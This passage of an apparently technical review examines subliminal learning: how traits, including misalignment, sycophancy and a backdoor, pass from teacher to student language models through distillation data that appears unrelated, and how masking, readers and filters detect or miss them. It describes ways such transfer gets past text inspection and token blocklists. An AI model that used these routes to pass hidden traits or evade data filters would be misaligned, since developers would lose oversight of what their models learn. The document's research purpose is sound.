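An experimenter can also mask tokens that have nothing to do with the trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work in which masking the divergence tokens, on which teachers with different biases would disagree, mostly removed the transfer. When the training data are lists of numbers, these tokens are numbers, so the result is evidence that unrelated tokens transmitted the trait. Transfer that persists after the trait's name is masked is weaker evidence, because it rules out only the possibility that the name transmitted the trait.

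Masking a trait token's neighbours, and comparing the result with masking random tokens, tests whether the trait transfers through related words. The comparison is fair only if the two sets of tokens contribute equally to the loss. For "seven", Madl matched the random tokens to the neighbours in number and frequency. But the teacher had raised the neighbours' probabilities in particular, so masking them probably removed far more probability from the student's training target, and part of the fall in transfer could come from losing that training signal. In the sycophancy experiments, Madl also matched the amount of probability removed. For "seven", the better evidence is that the neighbours' logits alone reproduced most of the transfer.

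### Changing the student and the teacher

If a trait reaches a student whose starting weights differ from its teacher's, the gradient theorem cannot explain it. Madl trained a student from a variant of Pythia-410M that was pretrained separately on a deduplicated version of the same data. In all eight comparisons, which covered several teacher strengths with and without the mask, this student acquired at least as much of the trait as one that shared the teacher's starting weights, so different starting weights gave no protection.

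Such a result does not prove overt imitation, because separately pretrained models respond weakly even to each other's number lists, which contain no trait token to copy. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* also notes that traits can pass between different models through text when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. Tang and colleagues point out that such text can convey more meaning than lists of numbers, so hints of the trait may have survived the filter.

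A failure to transfer is also ambiguous, because the student may be unable to acquire the trait by any route. Pythia-160M, for example, acquired almost nothing from teachers with a billion parameters or more, even when the target included "bear". The test therefore needs a positive control to show that the student can acquire the trait. *Beyond Owls* supplied one by training the Nemotron student directly on letter counting, which it had not learned from Qwen's answers.

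Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the weights of a Gemma and a Llama chat model, then used the same noisy copy as teacher and student in the usual experiment with animals and numbers. They expected noise to weaken a signal based on learned associations and strengthen one based on accidental connections. The change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama, which suggests that the signal depends on accidental connections. This evidence is indirect, because noise might also make a model's preferences easier to shift by fine-tuning. Giving the teacher and student different noise would show whether the increase depends on accidental connections that the two share.

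Comparing a student with a control trained on a matched placebo teacher shows how much of the student's change is due to the teacher's trait. The comparison does not identify the route, because overt imitation and hidden transmission would both make the student show more of the trait than the control. If the two teachers are poorly matched, the effects of their other differences can be mistaken for effects of the trait.

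Measuring a single trait can miss transfer. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured how a teacher with each of 30 traits affected all 30 in its student. Related traits formed consistent clusters, but a teacher's effect on its own trait in the student varied widely. A student could therefore show no change in the teacher's trait but a stronger related preference.

It also matters which prompts bring out the trait. Tang and colleagues took students trained on numbers and tested them on arithmetic and general-knowledge prompts, where an animal's name would be out of place. Training had raised the name's probability much more after favourite-animal prompts than after these, so the students had acquired more than a general tendency to produce the word.

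### Reading the trait from the data

Amram tested whether a model can recognise the source of a list of numbers. One copy of Olmo 3 7B wrote lists with an instruction to love owls and another with an instruction to love trains. The reader was the base model, before any training as an assistant. It computed the probability of each list x after a description of an owl-loving assistant and again after a description of a train-loving one:

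Λ(x) = log P(x | owls) − log P(x | trains)

A positive value favours owls. Amram measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that an owl-lover's list scores higher than a train-lover's, so guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.62 for single lists and 0.96 when Amram added up the scores of 30 lists. Accumulation alone can explain the rise, because if the scores are roughly normal and the lists are independent, an AUC of 0.62 for one list implies about 0.95 for 30. A student that trains on thousands of lists has far more evidence.

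When Amram instead asked chat models which assistant had written the lists, GPT-4.1 scored an AUC of 0.68 over 30 lists and the model that had generated them scored 0.61. The base model did worse at telling an owl-loving model's lists from those of a model with no instruction, scoring 0.70. The chat models scored 0.21 and 0.02 on that task. An AUC of 0.02 means that the scores separated the two sources almost perfectly, but with the labels reversed. A language model that fails to name the trait may therefore still respond to a difference in the data, so failed searches are weaker evidence that the signal is unreadable.

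The signal was also partly readable across model families, between Olmo and Qwen. In the clearest case, an assistant with a secret desire to harm the user had written ordinary, helpful answers, and the other family's base model recognised them nearly as well as the assistant's own base model did. If the same holds for number lists, the reader criterion could exclude the owl experiment, the original example of subliminal learning.

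Amram's reader chooses between descriptions that the experimenter supplies, so it cannot discover an unsuspected trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) tries to solve the harder problem of finding such traits. A reading may also fail only because the reader is weak, so Amram had the generating model score the data too, using its real instructions, to estimate how much signal there was to find. A successful reading shows that the information is present, but not that a student learns from it.

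A reader trained on many outputs from the same teacher, labelled by trait, can learn that teacher's accidental patterns, and its success may depend on them. The models that Morris and colleagues trained to recover prompts had this advantage, because their training examples came from the same Llama-2 model as the test examples. A test of whether a signal means anything outside the teacher's own family should use a reader trained only on outputs from unrelated teachers, or one without labelled training, like Amram's.

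The same approach could work on full distributions. Let p be the teacher's distribution at one position, and let r_A and r_B be the reader's distributions there after two descriptions of the teacher. The average score is:

Λ = Σ p(v) [log r_A(v) − log r_B(v)]

This is the average of Amram's score over all the tokens the teacher might have written, so it has no sampling noise. The experimenter would first have to remove the trait's tokens from all three distributions and rescale the remaining probabilities. Otherwise a raised probability for "bear" would reveal the trait.

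### Four cases

The table applies the four criteria to four cases: the bear preference with the full vocabulary in the loss, the masked word "seven", the function of a random network, and the digits learned from auxiliary logits. The last column contains predictions, because Amram's readers worked on other data.

| Case | Absent from the text or images | Absent from the target too | Needs shared starting weights | Unreadable by an unrelated model |
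|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear preference | Yes, apart from rare traces | No | No | Almost certainly not |
| Masked "seven" | Yes | The word is, related words are not | No | Probably not |
| Random network | Yes | Yes | Not established | Probably |
| MNIST auxiliary logits | Yes | Yes | Yes, at least in the output layer | Probably |

All four cases count as subliminal under the text criterion. Under the target criterion, the random network and MNIST count, but the bear preference does not. Whether "seven" counts depends on whether the trait is a liking for that word or for numbers in general, since the target still favours "eight" and "nine". If the definition requires shared starting weights, only MNIST clearly qualifies. It is unclear whether the random network does, because the reported test with a different base model used letter counting.

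Shared starting weights are better treated as evidence about the route than as part of the definition of subliminal learning. If the definition required them, it would exclude the faint transfer through number lists between separately pretrained models, even though nothing in those lists refers to an animal. Defining subliminal learning by whether a reader can find the trait in the data has a similar drawback, since a trait could stop counting as subliminal when someone built a better reader.

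### Whether transfer through unmasked logits deserves the name

The case for not counting this as subliminal follows from the original definition. If the target raises the probability of "bear", the training data is related to bears, and anyone with the teacher's probabilities could look that token up. The loss trains the student to match that raised probability, as in any other distillation. The owl experiment was surprising because its target contained only numbers.

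Using one name for both effects has already caused confusion. Talaei and colleagues credit Cloud and colleagues with showing that the signal lies "entirely in the soft logit distribution". But the owl students never received their teacher's probabilities, so the signal must have reached them through the sampled numbers.

The main argument for the broader use of "subliminal" is that people usually inspect text rather than probabilities. Someone who read every document in the bear experiment would have found almost nothing about bears, yet the student came to prefer them. In on-policy distillation, there may be no stored probabilities to inspect, because the teacher can score each new text during training and then discard the result. The broader use also fits the everyday meaning of the word, since a subliminal advertisement contains the product's name but shows it too briefly for the viewer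 to notice.

That argument shows a weakness in text inspection, which a researcher can describe without calling the transfer subliminal. The narrower use of "subliminal" is preferable because the two kinds of transfer need different remedies. Masking can remove a copied preference for bears, but it doesn't affect a signal in the relative probabilities of digits. A report of transfer through unmasked logits can say that the trait was absent from the text but present in the target probabilities. It should also mention any related words that remain, as in the "seven" experiment.

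### Traits without a trait token

Applying the target criterion requires a list of the tokens that express the trait. One could conceivably list the tokens that express a liking for bears, but not those that express misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers or users intend. Harmful advice can consist entirely of common words, and whether a word is harmful depends on what comes before it. For example, "yes" is sycophantic after a false claim but not after a true one.

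A broad trait can also be spread thinly over a whole answer. Suppose a teacher gives each of the 50 tokens in a reckless reply 1.05 times the probability that the student does. These probabilities multiply, so the whole reply is 1.05⁵⁰, or about 11, times as likely from the teacher as from the student. No single token stands out, and masking all 50 would remove much of the language.

The routes are hard to tell apart even for traits much simpler than misalignment. When Madl trained students on a preference for a class of brands, the class's total probability rose from 0.0023 to 0.77 despite the mask. Masking the class's members along with their neighbours reduced the transfer but did not stop it. The sycophancy that survived Madl's largest mask could have come from hidden transmission or from an incomplete mask. Madl therefore describes it as transfer with the triggering condition present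 in the prompts rather than transfer through unrelated data.

Narrow data makes it easier to classify the transfer of a broad trait as overt or subliminal. Cloud and colleagues transmitted misalignment through lists of numbers after removing those with bad associations, such as 666. An experimenter can check a few hundred numbers for such associations, but can't check every phrase in ordinary prose for recklessness. The misaligned students of Askin and colleagues trained on advice and summaries, and the evidence shows at most that this text contained few openly harmful answers, so it is unknown how much of the transfer was imitation.

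### Filtering a dataset of probabilities

A developer who filters a dataset of teacher probabilities has to filter the probabilities as well as the text. A blocklist removes named tokens, but a trait can still transfer through related words. An allowlist keeps only tokens known to belong in the data. The *Beyond Owls* backdoor experiment used this kind of mask, and the backdoor still transferred. An allowlist is also impractical for general prose, which can need almost any word.

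Sampled text is easier to filter than full token probabilities because the text is the whole training target. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) used sampled tokens in a filtering test in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* because teacher logits could leak demonstrations that the filter had removed. Hidden transmission through the text is still possible.

A developer who also has the teacher's base model can look for an overt trait before training the student. They can compare the two models' probabilities for each token across the whole dataset and list the tokens whose probability rose most in the teacher. This comparison would have revealed the bear preference, which looking only at the teacher's most common predictions would have missed.

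Madl ran a similar check on finished students, using students of trait-free teachers for comparison. In all 32 students, the masked trait token was among the five most abnormally raised tokens, so a single-token preference that escapes the filter can still be found after training. The scan also flagged the sycophantic student, but editing the output rows of the tokens it identified did not change the student's behaviour. Madl concludes that for traits like sycophancy, developers have to control which teacher they use and how they distil from it.
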